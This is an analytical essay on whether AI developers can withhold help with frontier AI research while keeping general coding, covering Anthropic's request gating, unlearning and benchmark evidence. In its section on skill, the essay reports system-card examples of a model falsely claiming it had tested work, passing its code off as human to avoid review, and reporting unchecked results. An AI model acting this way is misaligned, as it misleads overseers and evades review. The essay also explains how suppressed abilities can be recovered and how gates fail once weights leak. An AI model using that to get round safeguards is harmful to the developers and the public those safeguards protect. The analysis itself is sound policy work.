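# Can help with frontier AI research be removed from a model without harming its general coding?

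## What would be removed, and why anyone wants to remove it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. The strongest ones now write and fix software on request.

The owner of a web shop might paste in some database code and ask a model why the order page takes nine seconds to load. The model finds that the code queries the database once for every order, and rewrites it to query once for the whole page. An engineer at an AI company might paste in some logs and ask why a training run on several thousand chips keeps stalling. The model finds that one slow machine makes all the others wait, and writes a fix. Both people are asking for help with a bug, but since June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has treated them differently. Its strongest public model answers the shop owner, but if its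 screening software recognises the engineer's request as help with frontier AI research, the request goes to a weaker model or gets no answer.

Anthropic restricts what it calls frontier LLM development, which is building the most capable language models and their infrastructure. This is a narrow part of AI research assistance, a term that covers any help from a model with designing, training, testing or speeding up AI models. General coding is the ordinary software work that a restriction should leave alone. It includes everyday machine learning, such as a shop training a small model to predict next month's orders. The question is whether a developer can remove the research assistance and keep the general coding.

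### How a language model gets built

To build a model, engineers first gather text and code, remove duplicates and filter the rest. Claude Fable 5, the public model that launched with the June restriction, was trained on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The next step is pretraining. A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far), which engineers call the loss. No single chip can hold a model of this size or process that much text, so engineers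 split the work across thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow machine can stall the whole run.

A freshly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so it goes through post-training. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The last stage is serving, which means running copies of the finished model, with its weights now fixed, quickly and cheaply enough for the public to use.

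Someone has to decide how to do each of these things, mostly by running smaller experiments first. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and divided the work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, watch that runs don't crash, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. (A lot of the engineers' list would look at home in any software company.)

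AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. Models also filtered training data and graded answers. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop about using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that future models train on.

That was in mid-2025. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production codebases, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic also stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa, a researcher, has tried to work out what such figures imply. The increase doesn't mean that Anthropic did eight times as much research, because people still have to choose what to run and wait for the results. There are also signs that AI is making progress on the scientists' part of the work.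 The think tank IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. This result is suggestive at best, because it covers only one problem and two people.

### Why withhold the help

In Section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, published four months before it restricted anything, Anthropic warned that it "may be accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems". Those systems would carry risks like Claude's but might lack comparable safeguards. On this view, a company could handle its own models perfectly and still make the world more dangerous by helping a careless competitor catch up.

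Anthropic considers faster AI progress a problem in itself mostly because it leaves less time. Researchers have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. Safety teams get fewer rounds of practice, and the public and lawmakers get less chance to adapt. Toner and colleagues are also concerned about oversight, because people understand less of what the research process is producing as AI does more of the research.

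In February, Anthropic listed three ways in which it might speed up other developers. They might train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), they might pick up Anthropic's ideas through leaks or by studying its models, and its commercial success might draw more money and chips into the field. The list doesn't include rivals who use Claude for engineering work, such as the engineer with the stalled training run. Anthropic added that case in June, in the system card. It pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that automatic screening would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

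Anthropic wrote in February that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, and it gave arguments that speed could lower it. Speed might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, which is, if anything, a reason to help other American labs. Faster development might also mean that very advanced AI arrives before computer hardware becomes extremely plentiful and while developers still use something like today's methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

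The less flattering explanation is that Anthropic is protecting its lead, and its own documents give this some support. The terms of service rule out competing models even if the competitor is careful, and the first version of the restriction is listed in the system card's table of contents as "competitive use safeguards".

Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected with a counterproposal quoted in Fortune (2026). If the aim is to slow down self-improving AI, he argued, the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else should have access to it. This is a good challenge, since a company that feared speed most would presumably start by restricting itself. But it doesn't fully answer Anthropic's stated worry about developers with weaker safeguards. Howard's rule would give those developers the best available tool,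 and once they caught up, they could advance the frontier themselves. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Both motives probably play a part, and the published record isn't enough to tell them apart. The screening is based on a request's topic, not the sender's safety record, so a rule that holds back reckless rivals also holds back careful ones.

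### How much the help is worth

This matters much only if AI makes a real difference to the speed of AI research. The most direct evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an outside group that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

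METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is highly uncertain about this and would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on an index that Anthropic computes from its models' benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, which Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training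 compute isn't the cause of the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It gives the same reason for restricting Claude, and in both cases that reason is equally hard to tell apart from a commercial one.

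Anthropic's own estimate was lower. SiliconANGLE reported that in August the company judged that its research was not yet moving at double speed, though it was less confident of this than before. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

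A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much larger for the researchers themselves. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The argument goes like this:

- Progress comes from better algorithms multiplied by more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Say each used to supply half of the growth: algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
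- Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, output grows only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
- Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which pushes the figure up again, to maybe 10.

Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at around 12 times. This closely matches the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

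The bigger caveat for restricting outsiders is that METR studied Anthropic's own researchers, who were using unreleased models with a great deal of computing power. A rival who rents the public model presumably gains less, but METR's figure doesn't show how much less. That gain is probably growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and found rapid improvement in skills that bear on AI research.

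### Removal, suppression and gating

People say "remove" for several different things, and the differences matter a great deal here.

Removal, in the strict sense, means that the model lacks the ability however anyone asks. A developer can attempt this before training through data filtering, which leaves out papers and code about building large models so that the model never learns the skill. A developer can also attempt it after training through unlearning, which is further training meant to delete a chosen skill from the model's weights.

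Suppression means the ability is still in the weights but doesn't normally show. For example, a model that has learned to decline certain requests could still do the work, and an unusual prompt may be enough to make it do so.

A model fails an ordinary test whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed. To tell the two apart, someone has to try hard to get the ability back, for instance by training the model a little more on the missing subject. If the ability returns quickly, which researchers call relearning, it was probably only suppressed. Even data filtering can fall short of the strict standard. Anthropic left some material out of Claude's training data to reduce dangerous capabilities, but in the weapons chapter of its February report it considered it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with access to the weights could effectively undo this. That case concerns chemistry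 and biology, but the difficulty would be the same for AI research.

Gating leaves the model unchanged and works on one request at a time. A separate classifier labels each request or response as restricted or allowed. Anything it flags is blocked or goes to a less capable model, an arrangement called fallback. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted, so Fable's weights can still do whatever its gates block. Gating therefore only protects a model whose weights stay with the developer, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights gets the model without the gate.

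Real systems can mix these. The first version of the June restriction used a gate to switch on suppression. According to Fortune (2026), the same model still responded to a flagged request, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited and without telling the user.

### Two measurements

Judging any of these methods requires measuring both how much the model can still help with AI research and how much general coding ability it has lost. Unlearning researchers often speak of a forget set, which contains examples of the abilities to be removed, and a retain set, which contains examples of the abilities to be kept.

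A developer who wants to sell a model that codes well but can't help build the next Claude has to measure both how much research assistance the model still gives and how much general coding ability it has lost. A model that answers every question with gibberish would get a perfect score on the first measurement, and an unmodified model would get a perfect score on the second, but neither would be useful to the developer.

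Even moderate scores on both can mislead, because a method separates the two abilities only if it leaves the model better at general coding than a weaker model with the same research score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an edit lowers a model's score from 80 to 50 on a test of AI research and from 90 to 75 on a test of general coding. If last year's model also scores 50 and 75, selling that model would achieve the same thing, even though the edit lowered the research score by more than the coding score.

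Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5 include a pair of this kind, though for cybersecurity rather than AI research. On cybersecurity tasks, where the classifiers step in, Fable 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over. On tasks where the classifiers didn't step in, it roughly matched Mythos 5. A successful separation would look like this on benchmarks. But these results don't measure false positives, which are ordinary users' harmless requests flagged by mistake, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

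A developer can easily make both numbers look better than they should. Testing that stops at the first refusal can underestimate the remaining research ability, because a determined customer would rephrase the request or split it up. A coding test made up entirely of web shops can miss the damage to general coding, which is most likely in work similar to the restricted research, such as a student training a small image classifier or a company adapting an open model to its own documents.

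## Whether AI research can be told apart from other programming

Before a developer can remove help with frontier AI research and keep help with general coding, someone has to decide which requests belong to each. The two bugs at the start were easy to classify. The slow order page is general coding, and the stalled run on several thousand chips is frontier LLM development. A lot of code is harder to classify because AI researchers and other programmers both need it.

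### One program, four customers

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a program has to compute the product AB, and the matrices are too large for one chip. An engineer can cut A into vertical strips A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ and B into matching horizontal strips B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ, because

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ.

Chip k multiplies Aₖ by Bₖ, and then the chips add their n results together. A student could write a slow version. A fast version takes more thought, because each chip's result is as big as the whole product, and the chips would otherwise sit idle while those results travel between them. A good engineer has each chip send one piece of its result while it computes the next.

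Now suppose four customers ask a model for the fast version (the details are invented):

- A weather service wants it for a forecasting simulation on 512 chips.
- A university group wants it to train a small language model on 16 chips for five days.
- A safety team wants it to train a mid-sized model on 64 chips for a week, to find out whether a certain kind of training data makes models lie.
- A rival AI company wants it for a 90-day training run on 20,000 chips.

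Anthropic's stated reasons for its restriction clearly apply only to the rival. A rule might identify the rival by the knowledge in the answer, the skill the work requires, the scale of the project or its purpose.

### Knowledge

A knowledge rule restricts particular facts and methods. The best-known precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes all data about making atomic weapons secret until officials decide that it can be published, even data that a private person works out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this doctrine as a precedent. The paper is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

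This kind of rule would suit data filtering, since a filter can look for particular documents. But it doesn't catch the rival, because splitting a matrix product is textbook material. A leading lab's secrets are more like the exact mix of its training data, or the tricks that keep 20,000 chips busy. A model that learned mostly from public text may not know them, but a strong model might work out something just as good.

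A classifier could spot some restricted knowledge in the text of a request. Anthropic knows its own unpublished methods and could watch for them. But it can't list its rivals' secrets, and a new idea looks like any other code until somebody tests it.

Rules that restrict knowledge can also seriously harm ordinary software. Scher and colleagues note that until 1996 the US government used its arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, which it classed as a defence article. Online shops now depend on cryptography to take payments.

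### Skill

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for frontier models. These policies typically set thresholds for specific abilities, including automated AI research, but the thresholds apply to a model as a whole.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, because the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, and because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. In September Anthropic reached the same judgment about the next version, Mythos 5.1, for the same two reasons.

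The June system card has five examples of how Mythos 5 fell short of a competent human researcher. The model:

- reported a production release as healthy without checking properly
- claimed to have tested some work end to end when it hadn't
- tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review
- risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't looked in its own memory, which contained a solution
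- concluded that it had found a security problem from a test it never ran

All five are lapses in care and honesty rather than gaps in the model's knowledge of AI, and a web company would want them fixed as much as an AI lab would. If lapses like these are what separdates the model from a senior researcher, fixing them makes it better at both AI research and general programming, and there isn't much of a distinct research skill to remove. Five examples can't settle this, since researchers also need other skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running, though that judgement is useful outside AI too.

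A rule based on skill doesn't separate the four customers either. They all need linear algebra, networking and patient debugging, and the rival only needs more of them. A classifier can identify the task a customer wants done, but it can't easily estimate how much skill the task will take. A one-line request to make a program faster might need ten minutes of work or a month.

### Scale

Scale is a much better criterion. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers, recommended legal duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only the rival could plausibly meet both the compute and financial conditions.

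Scher and colleagues propose lower limits, prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. If all four customers use H100s, the university's run comes to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and needs no approval. The safety team's comes to about 4 × 10²² and needs monitoring. The rival's comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁶, or 150 times the 10²⁴ limit. The weather service isn't training an AI model, so the training limits don't apply, but it has more than 16 chips and would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

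One weakness is that the numbers go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Progress can also be sudden. They cite another estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Anthropic also expects the figure to fall and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities, which would bring back the problems of a skill rule.

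The other weakness, which matters more for screening requests, is that the scale usually isn't in the code. The program has a variable n for the number of chips, which the customer sets when the program starts. The number may appear in other files, such as a settings file that lists 20,000 chips. Anthropic's classifiers might find it there, since they check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, according to its customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. But a customer who wanted to hide the number could develop the program on eight chips and change the setting later. Researchers at the rival company try out most new ideas in small experiments anyway, so on an ordinary day their work may be no bigger than the safety team's.

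### Purpose

Purpose is the only one of the four that directly matches the complaint against the rival, but it is also the hardest to see. The four customers could send the same request, word for word. They could add a sentence about what the program is for, but any of them could falsely say it forecasts the weather.

*Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers, describes the restricted category more or less by purpose. A flagged request is one that "could help with the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Fortune reported that those terms were part of the reason for keeping the restriction after the June backlash. But "could help with" covers much more than work meant to build competing models. The weather service's program could help a competitor that obtained it, and so could a good text editor. Anthropic acknowledges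 that harmless machine learning work can set off the classifier.

To judge a request by its purpose, a developer has to consider who is asking as well as the text. Anthropic has started to do this in some form. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company is considering "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't explain what they are. Anthropic also has verification programmes that give security and life-science organisations more access, but its help pages mention no equivalent for AI researchers.

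### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Anthropic has never published a full definition of frontier LLM development. It has published examples, along with promises about what the restriction would not affect, and both have changed.

Anthropic's original system card of 9 June gave pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of ML accelerators (chips made for AI) as examples of restricted work, as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic promised that the restriction would not affect "the vast majority of coding work", as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi). Two days later, Anthropic revised the card, keeping the examples but changing the promise to cover "the vast majority of AI development or research".

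The second promise is much harder to keep than the first. Most coding has nothing to do with AI, so Anthropic could have kept the first promise even if it had blocked every AI researcher. To keep the second, it has to distinguish the AI research it blocks from the AI research it allows.

Anthropic's help page for the Fable models, including the later versions 5.1 and 5.2, lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a chip. Pretraining pipelines are no longer on the list. For Opus 5.5, a model from the class below Fable, Anthropic gives only one example, kernels for certain ML accelerators, and says most traditional machine learning and general coding should be unaffected.

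The new example, writing kernels for unusual AI chips, is easier to recognise than the old one, building a pretraining pipeline. Few people write such kernels, and those who do probably work for a company that makes the chips or has bought a lot of them, so Anthropic can also infer something about scale and purpose from the topic of the request. It can infer much less from a request about a pretraining pipeline, because search companies also collect and clean huge amounts of text. That may be why Anthropic dropped the old example, but the company hasn't said so. It also hasn't said that pipelines are now allowed, and the removal doesn't imply that they are, because the list only gives examples.

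A more recognisable example covers less. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, so a rival could train a frontier model on standard hardware without ever needing a kernel for non-standard hardware. The broader example, distributed training infrastructure, would cover the rival's matrix program, but it would also cover the university's and the safety team's. The word "frontier" should exclude those two, but nothing in the code shows whether a program is for frontier work.

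Anthropic restricts the best available help with these topics but doesn't treat the topics themselves as forbidden. When Fable or Opus 5.5 declines one of these requests, Opus 5 usually takes its place, and it can answer because it has no classifier for frontier LLM development.

### How the draft treaty defines restricted research

Scher and colleagues define restricted research by its effects. They would restrict only research that would "materially advance" the world toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, or that would make violations of the treaty harder to detect. The draft has four examples:

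- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to train outside monitored facilities, or to stay under the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications remains legal, and the draft encourages it. Its list of these includes drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

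The treaty's research rule draws the line in a different place from Anthropic's category. The rule covers new methods, so it wouldn't cover an engineer's repair of a stalled training run, though the separate limit on computing would stop the run itself. Anthropic's category can cover that repair because it includes routine engineering on very large systems. The treaty's research rule would allow the ordinary matrix program, but not a version that let a company train a large model across many small, scattered sites.

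A definition based on effects is hard to apply because nobody knows the effects in advance. A researcher who tries a new training method doesn't know whether it will cut costs dramatically, or at all. To deal with this, Scher and colleagues' draft would set up a Research Controls division. The division would decide which restricted research governments monitor and which they prohibit, answer researchers' questions about borderline projects, and redraw the boundary as the field changes. The draft also allows for on-site auditors at organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods.

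An office like this can interview people and take a month to decide, whereas a classifier has to decide almost immediately from text the customer supplied. So the treaty's definition may be of little use for screening requests, even if it works well for inspectors. The authors also concede that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", though they hope it will do almost no damage outside the field.

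### The case that a line exists

The best argument that AI research can be told apart from other programming is that a few tasks matter a lot at the frontier and are hardly ever done elsewhere, such as designing an AI accelerator or keeping 20,000 chips synchronized for three months. These tasks are rare because the equipment is so expensive. A developer could restrict only these tasks, without having to define AI research and without most programmers noticing.

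The small number of people who can do frontier AI work also suggests that it differs in some way from what others with technical knowledge of AI do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who put the number of people he would trust with a very expensive training run at under 150. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

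However, the work might differ from other programming only in the experience it requires. Hardly anyone has practised on 20,000 chips, and an employer with that much money at stake will want somebody who has. That could explain the small number even if the work only involves applying ordinary skills very carefully to unusual equipment.

### The case that ordinary skills add up to research

The opposing argument is that models build dangerous abilities out of harmless ones. If a model knows A and B, and together they imply C, then deleting C achieves little, because the model can work out C again. The developer could also delete A or B, but ordinary users need both. It could weaken the model's reasoning in general, but that would ruin the product. Or it could try to train a model that reasons well about everything except this combination, but such an exception is likely to be either shallow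 or damaging.

The matrix program fits this argument. A is the rule for cutting a matrix product into strips, which students learn in linear algebra. B is the ability to send data between machines, which every networked program needs. Even if everything about distributed training had been removed from a model, it could recombine the two from a short description of the problem.

But the argument only works for what a model can derive. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which of ten data mixtures performed best at full scale, because finding out takes expensive training runs. The same is true of the undocumented quirks of a particular chip. So facts that are expensive to discover are much better candidates for removal than methods that a model could reinvent.

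Reinventing things also takes effort and introduces mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that rebuilding a method takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If no one catches its errors, it succeeds about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% accuracy per step. A model that can test its own code will do better. So deleting C may slow down mediocre models quite a lot but hardly affect very good ones, which are the ones worth restricting.

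Some safety researchers would have a developer choose a scope, meaning the set of jobs the model is for, and try to remove everything else, instead of listing the abilities to delete. That way, no one has to foresee every dangerous ability. For example, a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines doesn't need to write any code, so a developer could remove all of its coding ability without finding the exact point where programming becomes AI research.

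This helps much less when the product is a general coding model, because its scope already includes most of what an AI researcher uses. The developer could narrow the scope to, say, websites and business software with no machine learning. That boundary would be easier to find than one inside AI research, but a shop that wanted to predict next month's orders would need a different tool.

### Safety research

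The safety team is the hardest of the four customers to place, and better wording wouldn't change that. The team has to train models on certain data to find out whether that data makes them lie, and it does this with the same tools that a company uses to make a product. Its purpose is different from the rival's, but it may produce the same results. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

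Sometimes one team has both purposes. A safety researcher at a rival company helps that company compete with Anthropic, but also works on safeguards. Anthropic says it worries about competitors because they lack those safeguards, so if the restriction slows that researcher down, it works against its stated aim.

The treaty's definition doesn't avoid this problem. A safety method that made training dramatically cheaper would count as restricted research whatever its inventor had intended. That is probably right for a treaty, since the method would be just as dangerous. But it means that neither rule can simply exempt "safety research", and someone has to look at each project.

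### A vague line can still be useful

A vague boundary between AI research and other programming can still be useful if it sorts the cases that matter correctly. Drivers know to turn their lights on at midnight, even though nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night.

Anthropic's category looks vague but useful for protecting general coding. The order page and nearly everything else programmers do are clearly outside it, and Anthropic first estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of its traffic. The category looks weaker as a way to withhold help with AI research, because a rival also needs help with cleaning data, fixing bugs and running small experiments, and any restriction that spares ordinary programmers would also allow much of that work.

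How much the vagueness matters also depends on the method. A developer that uses a gate can change the definition of AI research at any time, review complaints and consider who is asking. A developer that filters its training data has to choose a definition before training starts and keep it for as long as it sells the model. Anthropic has revised its wording at least twice since June. If it had used the first version to filter Fable 5's training data, it would have had to train a new model to apply a revision.

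## What test scores show about the overlap of skills

If AI research and general coding draw on different skills, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers have already tested many models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can look for such models without editing or training any.

### How to find a common factor

Statisticians usually begin by asking how much of a table of scores they can predict from a single number per model. Suppose four models take three tests (the scores are invented):

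| Model | Websites | Bug fixing | AI research | Common level | Predicted research score | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 46 | 23 | −15 | 25 | −2 |
| B | 62 | 52 | 41 | −5 | 35 | +6 |
| C | 78 | 68 | 39 | +5 | 45 | −6 |
| D | 84 | 74 | 57 | +15 | 55 | +2 |

The average scores are 70 on websites, 60 on bug fixing and 40 on AI research. Model A scored 14 points below average on websites, 14 below on bug fixing and 17 below on AI research. Its common level is the average of these three differences, −15, which predicts a research score of 40 − 15 = 25. The model actually scored 23, 2 points below the prediction.

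Real tests don't all rise with the common level at the same rate, so each test also needs a weight. A computer chooses a level fᵢ for every model and a weight wⱼ for every test to make the sum of (xᵢⱼ − wⱼfᵢ)² as small as possible, where xᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j minus the average for that test. Statisticians call this principal component analysis. (In this table the best weights are all equal, which is why a plain average works.)

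The common level accounts for 93% of the variation here, but the three tests may still not measure the same skill. C scores 16 points higher than B on both coding tests, yet lower on AI research. Exceptions like this can exist even when the percentage is high, and they show up only in the variation that the common level doesn't account for.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single number of this kind for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's version predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

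1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported.

The ECI alone can't reveal a separate research skill, because its formula represents each model's ability with a single number. Looking for such a skill requires comparing the index with a test of AI research and checking for differences in research scores that the index doesn't explain.

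### Most tests of AI research are also coding tests

That comparison needs a test that measures something other than coding, but most benchmarks of AI research involve a lot of ordinary programming. In MLE-bench a model enters past machine learning competitions, in PaperBench it tries to reproduce published papers, in KernelBench it writes fast kernels, and in PostTrainBench it post-trains another model. A model that can't get its code to run will do badly on all of them, however good its ideas are. So these scores would tend to rise with coding scores even if choosing good experiments were a completely separate skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes this criticism of MLE-bench and of RE-Bench, an older set of AI research problems.

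Coding tests have a different problem: the best models now get nearly every question right. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real bugs. Once most strong models score about that well, the test can't separate good coders from excellent ones. Their research scores will then look unrelated to coding ability, but only because their coding scores barely vary.

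A handful of benchmarks can also cover only part of AI research. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that go into it, in six categories.

### Testing research judgement separately

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure judgement separately from coding skill. The model being tested, called the Researcher, reads a problem and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs the program and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so every Researcher has the same programming help.

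The eight real problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another they designed but didn't use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that text predicts new text in all nine. The pool has well over a billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide, for instance, how many times to repeat the Zulu.

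Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and tested 20 models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

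They then plotted the multipliers against the ECI. Two straight lines, one for models before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and one for later models, account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. So skill at even the part of AI research that looks least like programming rises closely with general capability. The ECI covers more than coding, so this isn't quite a comparison of research with coding, but it's the closest one in these results.

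Release dates predict the multiplier just as well, though. Two lines drawn against the date account for 96% of its variation. Newer models have had more computing power and better training and are better at almost everything, so any two skills that improved over these three years would appear closely related.

The change of slope is the best hint that the skills vary independently. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before. Perhaps developers found a way to improve research judgement in particular. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break in the trend over time when they measured how good the final results were instead of how quickly models reached them, so the change of slope may come from their choice of measure.

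The trend is more useful for comparing an edited model with a weaker, unedited one. On the recent trend, a model 4.6 ECI points lower needs about twice as much computing to get the same experimental results. So an edit that doubles the computing a model needs is worthwhile only if it lowers general capability by less than about 4.6 points. Otherwise, the developer could do as well by selling the weaker model. The 4.6-point figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points.

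TasteVal can't show whether invention varies independently of other skills, because none of the submissions checked for it showed any. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how original they were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

### Where models do well and badly

Results from particular kinds of work are much less even, but the unevenness doesn't follow a line between coding and AI research.

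OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents could complete 79% of jobs monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of jobs writing the code for serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did better on the work that sounds more like AI research. Only AI developers need to monitor training runs, while serving code has a lot in common with other software that has to answer many users quickly.

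Difficulty probably explains much of this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the failed tasks as complex coding, and watching a run for trouble may be easier. The figures are also OpenAI's own estimates. Outsiders can't check these estimates or most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic.

METR's November results suggest a different dividing line, between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,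 which has little to do with AI research, so the weakness seems to extend beyond that subject.

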